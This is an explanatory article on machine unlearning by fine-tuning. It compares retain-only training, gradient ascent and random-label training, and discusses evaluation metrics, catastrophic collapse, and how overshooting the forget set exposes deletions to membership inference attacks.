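# Fine-tuning as a machine unlearning method: overfitting the forget set and losing performance on retained data

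## What it means to make a model forget by fine-tuning

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) traces the field to the "right to be forgotten" in privacy law, under which people can ask a company to delete their personal data. Deleting the records does not change a model that the company has already trained on them.

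Other reasons to make a model forget have since emerged. BlueDot Impact's *What is machine unlearning and why is it useful?* lists copyrighted text that a court may order a developer to remove, and knowledge that could help someone build a bioweapon. Another reason is wrong labels, which people often find only after training. De Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, mention two well-known image collections, COCO and DDSM, that researchers corrected after publication. The corrections led to better models.

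Training a new model from scratch without the deleted examples guarantees that it contains nothing from them, but this can be very expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, and no developer will pay that again for each deletion request. Retraining is also slow at smaller scale. On Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs with roughly a fifth of the labels wrong, de Santana and Cordeiro needed 422 minutes to retrain a classifier without the bad examples. Adjusting the existing classifier took 41 minutes and came within 1.1 percentage points of the retrained classifier's accuracy. Because of such savings, unlearning for neural networks usually means fine-tuning, which changes the trained model's weights a little to try to approximate the model that retraining would have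 produced.

### Three ways to update the weights

For example, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, might have to forget 500 of them, picked at random. Those 500 are the forget set, and the other 49,500 are the retain set. "Retain set" can also mean a smaller sample of the 49,500, if the unlearning procedure uses only that sample. The retrained model, which papers also call the oracle or the gold model, is trained from scratch on all 49,500.

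Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's prediction is on an example. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At $p = 0.99$ the loss is about 0.01, at $p = 0.01$ it is about 4.6, and as $p$ approaches zero it grows without limit. For a language model, researchers average the same quantity over the tokens (word pieces) of a text. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, so a training step moves the weights $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

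$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

The step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate, and one pass through the data is called an epoch. Fine-tuning means taking more steps of this kind, starting from a trained model.

The mildest form of unlearning continues training on the retained pictures without using the 500 in the forget set. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose abilities that further training does not reinforce. The model usually forgets too little. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attribute-to-Delete* that the original training has already driven down the loss on the forget set, and that more training on retained data hardly changes the predictions there. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) tested retain-only fine-tuning against about eight alternatives in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* and called it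 a poor method that "fails to forget".

Gradient ascent goes at the forget set directly. It flips the sign of the training step, so that each update raises the loss on a forgotten picture $x_f$ with label $y_f$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_f, y_f)$$

This takes little compute because it uses 500 pictures rather than 49,500. But the formula has no stopping point, and enough steps can cause collapse, in which the model loses general ability until its output is meaningless. A common fix is to add ordinary training on the retain set. The combination is called descent-ascent here and GradDiff or NegGrad+ in papers.

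The remaining option is to train on random labels. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposed giving each forgotten example a randomly chosen wrong label and then training for a few iterations on the altered data. The version described in *Deep Unlearn* (2024) draws new labels every epoch from all the classes and trains on the retain set at the same time. Since this is ordinary training, the loss goes down towards zero and cannot grow without limit. But a cat picture labelled "truck" in one epoch and "ship" in the next pushes the model, on average, towards giving all ten classes equal probability. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. It showed that training on random labels alone for long enough moves the classifier towards having no preference between labels, which is very different from the retrained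 model.

He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, ran the 500-picture case, and these are their averages over five runs:

| Model | Forgotten pictures classified correctly | Unseen test pictures classified correctly | Forgotten pictures flagged as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 92.8% | 93.3% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 98.7% | 93.4% | 86.9% |
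| Trained with random wrong labels plus the retain set | 92.5% | 93.0% | 45.0% |

Gradient ascent is missing because He and colleagues list only the methods that did well in a given setting.

A model that has forgotten a picture, in this sense, can still classify it correctly. The model in the top row never trained on the 500 pictures, but it classifies about 464 of them correctly, nearly the same rate as for any unseen picture, because the 49,500 other pictures are enough to learn to recognize cats and trucks.

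### Measuring success

Hayes and colleagues list three aims for an unlearned model: producing it should take less computation than retraining, it should behave like the retrained model, and it should stay about as accurate as the original on test data. The obvious way to check its behaviour is to measure accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and unseen test data, and compare each figure with the retrained model's. Comparing weights would reveal little, because two training runs on identical data can end in quite different weights, and reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without changing its outputs.

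However, accuracy is a coarse measure. In the table, training with random labels matches the retrained model almost perfectly on forgotten pictures, partly because He and colleagues tuned every method to match it on those pictures. Someone who is unlearning to avoid retraining has no retrained model to tune against. Averages can also hide damage to particular examples. Dolgova and Stich found that predictions can differ from the retrained model's mainly on examples that resemble the forget set, while the overall scores look good.

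A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs, not just its top label, to guess whether an example was in the training data. The last column of the table comes from a crude attack of this type, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. It flags 80% of the forgotten pictures as training data even for the retrained model, which never trained on them, so the percentage is useful mainly in comparison with that baseline. After training with random labels, the figure drops to 45% because the model has become unusually unsure about those pictures. An attacker who knows this can look for that uncertainty to pick out the pictures that were supposed to be hidden.

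Kurmanji and colleagues use a version whose score is easier to interpret. They train a small classifier to distinguish the unlearned model's losses on forgotten pictures from its losses on test pictures, then test it on held-out losses. An accuracy of 50% is ideal for unlearning because it means the classifier does no better than guessing. Stronger attacks build a separate rule for each example. The attacker prepares many models that have unlearned the example and many that never trained on it, then checks which group the target model resembles more. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks with one rule for all examples, which most unlearning papers had reported, substantially overstate the privacy that unlearning gives. A score near 50% from one of these weaker attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the model has forgotten.

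Even a strong attack can fail to detect that unlearning has ruined the classifier. If the classifier outputs noise, its outputs on forgotten pictures look exactly like its outputs on unseen ones, so the attacker can only guess and the unlearning method gets a perfect score. Georgiev and colleagues make this point against the strongest attack then in use, but it applies to any test that only checks whether outputs on forgotten and unseen examples look alike.

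Their own measure closes it by going back to the definition of unlearning. Training is random, so retraining produces a whole distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution. It is approximate, with tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set of models $O$

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in O] + \delta$$

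and the same holds with the two swapped. Nobody can check this over millions of weights. KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, checks one number per example instead: the margin, roughly how strongly a model favours the correct label over the others. For an example $x$,

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{margins of retrained models at } x \,\|\, \text{margins of unlearned models at } x\big)$$

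where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they coincide. Georgiev and colleagues compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, on forget, retain and validation examples, and report the 95th percentile as well as the average, so that a minority of badly handled examples shows up. A noise-producing classifier does terribly, as its margins look nothing like those of a retrained model.

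Training two hundred models is feasible for CIFAR-10 but not for a large language model. Much of the evidence on language models comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data contains nothing about them, so the stand-in for the retrained model requires only fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the retained authors. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still describes TOFU as widely used.

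One of TOFU's two scores is forget quality, which is based on a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. The ratio is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, with an adjustment for length. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the model that never trained on the forgotten authors, and its p-value is the forget quality. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That is generous, because a high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and with two forgotten authors it has only 40 questions in which to find one.

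Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. The benchmark measures three things (the probability of the right answer, the overlap of the generated answer with the reference text, and a version of the truth ratio) on each of three question sets, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. A single low score greatly lowers the harmonic mean. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

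Maini and colleagues show why neither score is reliable on its own. When they trained models to forget 10 or 20 authors, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. Some produced gibberish on all the question sets after two epochs, and one answered a question about an author's future plans by repeating the word "running".

### Two meanings of overfitting the forget set

Overfitting usually means fitting the training examples in ways that do not generalize to other data. In unlearning, people use the word for two different problems.

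Overshooting means raising the loss on a forgotten example above the retrained model's loss on it. The retrained classifier gets about 464 of the 500 pictures right, so an unlearned classifier that gets only 200 right has overshot badly and has a weakness on those pictures that no model trained without them would have. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, He and colleagues observed that continued training with random labels lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to the retrained model's level and then below it. The person running the procedure cannot see that level, a difficulty known as missing targets.

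After narrow forgetting, a model no longer answers the exact examples used in unlearning but still answers rewordings or related questions. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* with facts about the *Challenger* disaster. A model may no longer answer how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, but still name the *Challenger* when asked which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Maini and colleagues had already warned that an algorithm might change a model's outputs only around a particular query, "creating a false promise of unlearning".

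The terminology is inconsistent. Peleg and colleagues call narrow forgetting "under-forgetting", while *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses "superficial" for forgetting that leaves paraphrases intact. "Over-forgetting" is more confusing, because He and colleagues use it for overshooting and Peleg and colleagues use it for damage to knowledge that the model should have kept.

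A model overshoots when it forgets too much on the chosen examples, and its forgetting is narrow when it forgets too little everywhere else. One model can have both faults, with a very high loss on the exact question even though it still gives the fact when the question is reworded. Narrow forgetting is hardly a fault when the forget set is 500 random pictures, since a model retrained without them would still recognise cats in other pictures. It is a fault when the forget set describes an invented author, because a model that never read about the author would not know the facts in any wording.

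### What the forgetting is for

How high the error on forgotten examples should be depends on why someone wants the data removed. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues argue, it should be only as high as the retrained model's, because a conspicuously bad prediction can reveal that an example was deleted. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) avoid the need for the retrained model by requiring the loss on forgotten examples to be close to the loss on unseen examples of the same classes. If the examples taught the model a bias, both groups instead seek the highest possible error on the forget set, so that the model never repeats the predictions it learned there, as long as it remains accurate on other data.

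Unlearning that works well for bias removal can make privacy worse. SCRUB, the method Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its predictions on the retain set in place. It was their most consistent method for producing high error on forgotten data without harm elsewhere, which is the goal in bias removal. But when they used it to forget 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class, it left those pictures less private than they had been in the original model. The simple membership attack picked them out 78% of the time after SCRUB, compared with 65% for the original model and 54% for the retrained model.

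Removing dangerous knowledge is more like correcting bias than protecting privacy. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons needs to know whether rewording a question can still draw out the knowledge, not whether the model's errors look natural. Stanford AI Lab's *Machine Unlearning in 2024* adds that correcting a model can be useful without formal guarantees, unlike deleting data to meet a legal requirement.

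The retrained model is sometimes the wrong target for unlearning. De Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with pictures of unrelated things under arbitrary labels. The model trained on this mixture scored 95.1% on test data, while a model retrained without the unrelated pictures scored 91.0%, apparently because even mislabelled photographs had helped the first model learn what pictures look like.

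## How gradient ascent on the forget set runs away

The reason to train on the forget set at all is that training only on the retain set usually forgets too little. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, proved this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number $x^\top w$ from an input $x$ and the loss is the squared error. They assume more weights than training examples, so that many different weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Training picks the smallest of these, $w_o$. Now take the gradient of the loss on the $n_r$ retained examples, with inputs $X_r$ and targets $y_r$:

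$$\nabla_w \frac{1}{n_r}\lVert X_r^\top w - y_r\rVert^2 = \frac{2}{n_r}\, X_r\,(X_r^\top w - y_r)$$

At $w_o$ the bracket is zero because $w_o$ already predicts every retained target exactly. The first fine-tuning step therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and so does every later step. The "unlearned" model is the original model, with zero loss on the forget set.

If the forgotten and retained examples use separate input features, the retrained model, unlike the fine-tuned one, puts no weight on the forgotten examples' features. It predicts zero for all of those examples, so its loss on them is the average squared target. Ding and colleagues also let the two groups share features, and the fine-tuned model still has zero loss on both groups, however many features overlap.

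The CIFAR-10 test fits the theory. The task was to forget a whole class. The retrained model had never seen that class's label and got none of its pictures right, but the original model still recognised about 92% of them after fine-tuning on the other classes. Fine-tuning therefore failed to remove the class, though it took about a thirtieth of the time retraining did and reached nearly the same test accuracy, 94.4% compared with 94.8%.

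In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) conclude more broadly that low loss on retained data cannot define successful unlearning if the original model already minimises that loss. The original model would meet this definition without forgetting anything. They instead define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest weights.

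They also prove a result that seems to rule out gradient ascent when the model fits every training example exactly and an exact fit minimises the loss. Because the forget set was part of the training data, the model is then at a minimum of both the retain loss and the forget loss, so both gradients are zero. Any update that combines a step down the retain loss, a step up the forget loss and some random noise is reduced to the noise.

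Gradient ascent can change a well-trained classifier or language model only because these models train on cross-entropy. The loss $-\log p$ reaches zero only at $p = 1$, which finite logits never give exactly. A well-trained model therefore has tiny but nonzero gradients on the forget set, and ascent makes them grow.

### Why the push never fades

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each possible answer, its logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probability of the correct answer $y$:

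$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

Ordinary training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the correct logit up with a strength of $1 - p_y$. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The push shrinks as the model improves, which is why training stabilizes.

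Gradient ascent pushes the logits by the same amounts as descent, but in the opposite direction. The downward push on the correct logit grows from 0.1 at $p_y = 0.9$ to 0.5 at $p_y = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $p_y = 0.01$, so ascent pushes hardest on examples the model has already forgotten. It also raises each wrong logit in proportion to that label's probability $p_k$, so the most likely wrong label gains most. For example, if the model partly mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog, ascent makes it increasingly confident that the picture shows a dog instead of leaving it uncertain.

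Gradient methods stop where the gradient is zero, but as $p_y$, the probability the model gives a forget example's label, falls toward zero, the size of the loss gradient with respect to that label's logit approaches 1. The loss also has no maximum, since each halving of $p_y$ adds another 0.69. The objective doesn't include the retrained model's loss, so gradient ascent continues past that level. It doesn't include data outside the forget set either, so losing performance on that data doesn't affect the objective.

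Suppose that there are only two possible answers, and that each step of gradient ascent lowers the gap between their logits by $0.1 \times (1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct one. Starting from 0.99, $p$ takes about 925 steps to fall to 0.9, about 100 more to reach 0.5, 30 more to reach 0.1 and 25 more to reach 0.01. The loss then climbs by about 0.1 per step for as long as the run lasts, and a thousand steps later it is above 100. If a retrained model would give the correct answer a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, $p$ stays in that range for only about 35 steps, after taking nearly a thousand to fall from 0.99 to 0.8.

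In practice the slow start is often much shorter, because researchers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW. This optimiser rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so tiny gradients don't necessarily produce tiny steps.

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, in logistic regression, gradient ascent increases the distance from the original weights in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the model has weights and that those examples point in nearly perpendicular directions. Once the model has forgotten an example $x$, the gradient for the correct answer's weights is roughly $x$ itself, so its size stops changing and the weights keep moving at a constant rate. The paper proposes a loss that fades as forgetting proceeds, which makes the distance grow only logarithmically.

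In deep networks, the weights can grow at an accelerating rate. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the change in the weights also depends on how sensitive the logits are to those weights, and that sensitivity tends to rise as the weights in other layers get larger. Larger weights then produce larger gradients, which increase the weights further.

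*Stable Forgetting* (2025) measured this in Phi-1.5B, a small language model, using descent-ascent and LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Over 1,000 iterations, the size of the weights and gradients in the network's feed-forward layers grew to around 100,000. When the experimenters passed the added weights through a sine function, which cannot exceed 1, the sizes stayed between 10 and 100. The run included ordinary training on retained data, so a retain loss does not automatically prevent this growth.

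### Random labels have a resting point

Training on random labels also attacks the forget set directly, but its loss has a minimum. If each new label comes at random from all $K$ classes, the average loss on a forgotten example and its gradient on the originally correct logit are

$$\bar{\ell} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \bar{\ell}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - \frac{1}{K}$$

The gradient is zero when every class has probability $1/K$. With ten classes, the two methods compare like this:

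| Probability of the correct answer | Downward push under ascent | Downward push under random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.09 (upward) |

Training on random labels changes the model most at the start, while it is still confident in the original label, and less as it loses confidence. If that confidence falls below 0.1, the updates raise it again. The average loss cannot fall below $\log 10$, about 2.3, where the updates average out to zero.

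In the procedure from *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, each example keeps the same wrong label throughout training. This loss cannot run away either, because the push towards the wrong label fades as the model learns it. The model ends up memorising the wrong label.

Training on random labels is stable because its loss has a minimum, but at that minimum the model gives all ten classes equal probability, which the retrained model is far from doing. One still has to balance the random labels against the retain set, or stop early, to end up near the retrained model. A mistake here does much less damage than with gradient ascent, where it can destroy the model.

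### Collapse in language models

The term "catastrophic collapse" comes from *Negative Preference Optimization*, whose 2024 experiments tracked gradient ascent step by step on Llama-2-7B-chat, using the TOFU benchmark of invented authors. When the task was to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. Adding ordinary training on the retained authors did not change this pattern. With 10 or 20 authors to forget, forget quality never reached 0.05, the paper's threshold for meaningful forgetting, and it soon dropped to almost zero.

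Forget quality falls even though ascent does nothing except forget, because the score measures similarity to the retrained model. That model still writes fluent sentences and gives the true answer moderate probability. Ascent lowers this probability until the unlearned model briefly resembles the retrained one, then keeps lowering it, so the two become less alike.

An experiment on artificial data in the same paper shows that a model can seem to have unlearned successfully if only the forget set is checked, even as it gets worse on the retained data. The task was to make a simple classifier forget 200 points and keep 1,000 others. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the classifier's predictions on the forgotten points very close to those of the retrained model, but its predictions on the retained points kept drifting away from the retrained model's.

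In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) left plain gradient ascent out of their main comparison of fourteen methods because it never converges, and ran it separately to show the divergence. In the run they logged, on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the loss on retained text rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. A model guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an average loss of about 11.8 per token. At the end of their ablation test, model utility was 0.000.

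These runs began from models that other unlearning methods had already altered, and the utility figure covers only one of the five starting models. They are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a freshly trained model would collapse, but better evidence about the direction of change, which the derivative predicts.

The ruined model had excellent scores on forgotten material in the same test, since its answers had no overlap with the correct ones. Yin and colleagues then trained it on 20 of the forgotten examples to see whether the others would come back. The overlap rose only to 0.040, the lowest figure of any variant in the ablation, but it is very hard to recover information from any model that can no longer produce language.

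Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, report an even more extreme case. Pang and colleagues used plain ascent to make OPT-2.7B, an older language model, forget Harry Potter, and the model's perplexity reached about $10^{71}$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this corresponds to a loss of about 163. Random guessing would give a perplexity of around 50,000, the size of the model's vocabulary. In both cases the models did far worse than random guessing because they gave almost no probability to the words that came next.

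### Whether better tuning rescues ascent

These runs might have gone better with smaller or fewer steps. *Deep Unlearn* is a good test of this for image classifiers. The benchmark compared 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, each time with a random tenth of the training data to forget. For each combination, it ran three searches of 100 settings each for every method. The searches favored settings that brought accuracy close to the retrained model's and defeated a simple membership attack, which gave ample opportunity to find a good stopping point for gradient ascent.

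It did badly anyway. The benchmark sorted the methods into three groups by how far their accuracy on retained, forgotten and test pictures deviated from the retrained model's. Ascent landed in the worst group in seven of the nine combinations and in the middle group once. In the remaining case it failed to produce a usable model from every starting point. The results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18, a standard image network, show what went wrong:

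| Model | Retained pictures correct | Forgotten pictures correct | Test pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Retrained from scratch | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 98% | 55% | 54% |
| Random labels plus the retain set | 100% | 55% | 52% |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% |

Ascent lowered accuracy on the retained pictures almost exactly as much as on the forgotten ones, so it made the classifier worse in general and hardly singled out the pictures it was supposed to remove. It ran at about 40 times the speed of retraining, but this is of little use because the resulting classifier had only 24% test accuracy. *Deep Unlearn* recommends that researchers stop using plain ascent as a baseline and compare new methods with descent-ascent instead.

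Surprisingly, retain-only fine-tuning matches the retrained model almost perfectly in the table. It was in the best group for eight of the nine combinations and in the middle group for the other. This is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' theorem, or with the poor results that Kurmanji and colleagues reported for the method.

The task probably explains part of this. A model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-100 still classifies 55% of those pictures correctly, so unlearning only has to remove what the original model memorized about particular pictures. A model retrained without a whole class gets 0% on that class, and fine-tuning on the remaining classes doesn't push accuracy that low.

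Tuning also matters because the theorem describes a model whose retain gradient is exactly zero, while a real classifier has small gradients left. With 300 attempts, a search can find settings that move the classifier far from its original weights. But identifying those settings required comparison with the retrained model, which a developer normally lacks. Well-tuned retain-only training is therefore a fair baseline for judging other methods in a benchmark, but much less dependable for use on a deployed model.

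Networks with matching accuracy can still differ internally. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, used several methods to remove 20% of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained network, 89.7% for the original, 84.4% after descent-ascent, 79.6% after retain-only fine-tuning and 75.5% after training on random labels. These three unlearning methods had each damaged features that the original network had and that retraining would have kept or replaced. The comparison does not include plain ascent.

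### Whether ascent undoes training

Shankar and colleagues reject the usual argument for gradient ascent, which is that training on an example lowered its loss, so raising the loss should remove the example's influence. A neural network's weights result from a long series of updates, each of which depended on all the earlier ones. Most of what a model learned from a particular picture came from gradients early in training, when the weights were very different. Ascent uses the gradient at the end of training, which points in a different direction, so it takes the weights along a new path instead of back along the old one.

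The simple argument holds in at least one setting. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyses small trained networks whose first-layer weights are, up to a small error, a sum of the training inputs, each input $x_i$ multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_i$. Ascent on one example moves the weights along that example's term, so a step of the right length, set by $\lambda_i$, subtracts the term. If $\lambda_i$ is zero, the example contributes nothing to the sum, so there is nothing to subtract. The inputs also have to be nearly perpendicular, so that subtracting one has little effect on predictions for the rest.

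According to that result, gradient ascent goes in the right direction, at least for simple networks and unrelated examples, and the difficulty is how far to step. The theorem specifies the step length, but the ordinary procedure doesn't, and it takes many steps on hundreds of examples that are often similar to each other.

Dolgova and colleagues found a different limit by asking which features ascent removes and which it builds. They constructed data with two clues to the label. The first is a shortcut that works for every example, and the second is the product of two signs, which matches the label on retained examples and contradicts it on forgotten ones. They scaled the data so that the second clue cancels out over the full training set, even if the forget set is tiny. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut, while a model retrained without the forget set eventually relies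 almost entirely on the second clue. To match the retrained model, the original model has to learn a feature it never had, so erasing features is not enough.

Training on random labels never produces the retrained model. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the new feature, and adding training on the retain set does not change the ratio. Gradient ascent does better because, to make the model wrong on the forgotten examples, it has to weaken the shortcut, which is right about them, and strengthen the product of signs in the direction that is wrong for them. That direction is right for the retained examples, so both changes move the model towards the retrained one.

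However, Dolgova and colleagues prove that when the shortcut is strong enough, or the initial weights are small enough, ascent needs nearly as long to reach the retrained model's balance of features as retraining would. Even then, nothing in the objective stops ascent at that balance.

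## Pushing forgotten examples past what a retrained model would show

Gradient ascent has no stopping point of its own, so the developer has to choose one. Ideally, the loss on each forgotten picture would stop rising when it reached the loss a retrained model would have on that picture. The developer cannot know these targets without retraining, and they differ between pictures because a retrained model classifies many of them correctly with near certainty and gets others wrong. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem and credit Hayes and colleagues with identifying it.

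Text has the same problem. In a web article on their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that has to forget the Harry Potter books. One sentence in the books, "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", could almost as easily come from another novel or a legal case. A model that had never read Harry Potter might predict it nearly as well as one that had. Raising the loss on this sentence as much as on one full of spells would damage the model's ordinary English.

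The target for an example also depends on what else is in the forget set. If a developer deletes one picture of a dog, retraining barely raises the loss on it because many similar pictures remain. If the developer deletes all the pictures of dogs facing the same way, the loss on each can rise much more. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when they tried to predict retrained models' outputs on CIFAR-10. For random forget sets, they only needed to know how much each picture had affected the model's prediction on that same picture. For groups of similar pictures, they also needed to know how the pictures had affected predictions on each other.

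### Three pictures and one number of steps

The two-answer model from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Suppose that it has to forget three cat pictures, that it gives "cat" a probability of $p = 0.99$ on all of them at the start, and that retraining would give these results:

| Forgotten picture | Probability of "cat" after retraining | Loss after retraining | Steps of ascent to get there |
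|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cat | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 510 |
| A cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.70 | 0.36 | about 1,005 |
| A hairless cat in a knitted costume | 0.05 | 3.00 | about 1,065 |

The original model recognises the cat in the costume only because it memorised that picture. The step size depends only on the current probability, so the probabilities for all three pictures fall together. After 1,005 steps, the probability for the half-hidden cat matches what a retrained model would give. The probability for the ordinary cat has also fallen to 0.70, although a retrained model would give 0.98, and the probability for the cat in the costume is still far too high. After sixty more steps, the cat in the costume matches the retrained model, but the probability for the ordinary cat has also fallen to 0.05.

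At about step 1,040, the average loss on the three pictures is 1.12, the same as the retrained model's average. Anyone checking only the average would accept this model, but its loss is higher than the retrained model's on two of the pictures and lower on the third.

In a real network, the predictions for different pictures would change at different rates, because the pictures' gradients differ in size and a step on one picture changes the predictions for others. A single stopping time would suit every picture only if all the predictions happened to reach their targets at the same time, and nothing in the objective makes that happen.

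Gradient ascent can overshoot even when there is a single, known target. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a linear model with 400 weights to 100 artificial data points, then unlearned five of them. They penalized large weights so that only one set of weights was best for the remaining 95 points, and they measured the distance to it after every step. Descent-ascent approached this target quickly and then moved away again, whether the penalty was weak or strong. At first, raising the loss on the five points changed the weights much as training towards the retrained model's predictions would. Once the predictions for those points had passed the retrained model's, the updates should have reversed direction, but ascent kept moving the predictions further away.

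### Tracking individual pictures

Georgiev and colleagues tested for overshooting on real pictures using SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of many retrained models. As unlearning went on, they computed how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that distribution. The likelihood is highest when this average equals the retrained models' average and drops on either side, so for a picture that overshoots, it rises and then falls.

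Different pictures came closest to matching a retrained model at different times, and the match then got worse for many in the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues highlight the pictures that ended more than 10% below their best match, but do not count them. Such declines were rare when they instead trained the model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs. Both procedures fine-tune the same kind of network, so this supports their explanation that overshooting comes from the lack of targets to train toward, not from fine-tuning itself.

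SCRUB's rewinding rule returns the model to the point in training where its average error on the forget set is closest to its average error on similar unseen examples. This can correct the average, but it uses the same stopping point for every picture.

### How a high loss gives away a deletion

Before unlearning, an unusually low loss on an example suggests that it was in the training data. If unlearning overshoots, the loss rises above what it would be for an example the model had never seen. This is just as revealing, because an attacker can use a difference in either direction.

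Hayes and colleagues saw the direction reverse in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 added items: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of invented private information, such as a named woman's salary, and 100 false or hostile answers. The model memorised all 300. They then made it forget one group at a time over ten epochs. After each epoch, they compared each item's loss with its loss in other models that had forgotten it and in models that had never trained on it.

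After two epochs, the losses on the random strings largely matched those in models that had never seen them. From the third epoch the losses were too high, and the attack began to succeed again. By the tenth it worked as well as it had before unlearning. Losses on private information changed much more slowly, and ten epochs were too few to stop the attack, which was still right nearly 80% of the time.

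The paper does not make entirely clear which method produced these curves. It attributes them to "GradDesc", which it defines as training on the retained data alone, but its description of a follow-up experiment uses that name in one place and the name for gradient ascent in another.

In the follow-up, Hayes and colleagues set a target probability for each random string, using models that had never trained on the strings. They left a string out of further updates whenever its probability fell below the target, and they stopped the run once more than half the strings were out. Many of the excluded strings kept becoming less probable anyway. Hayes and colleagues think the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, so updates on the remaining strings affected the excluded ones too. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Knowing the targets is therefore not enough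 if changing one example's probability also changes the probabilities of similar examples.

Even a perfect match to the retrained model hides a deletion only from people who never had the old model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 documents and then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. Retraining cannot overshoot, because it defines the target, but the change in loss between the two models still separated deleted from retained documents with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flagging documents would be less reliable if deletions were rare. Gulati and Wunder project that with one deleted document for every 100 retained, only 37% to 79% of the documents flagged by the two best detection methods would actually have been deleted.

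### An attack built for each example

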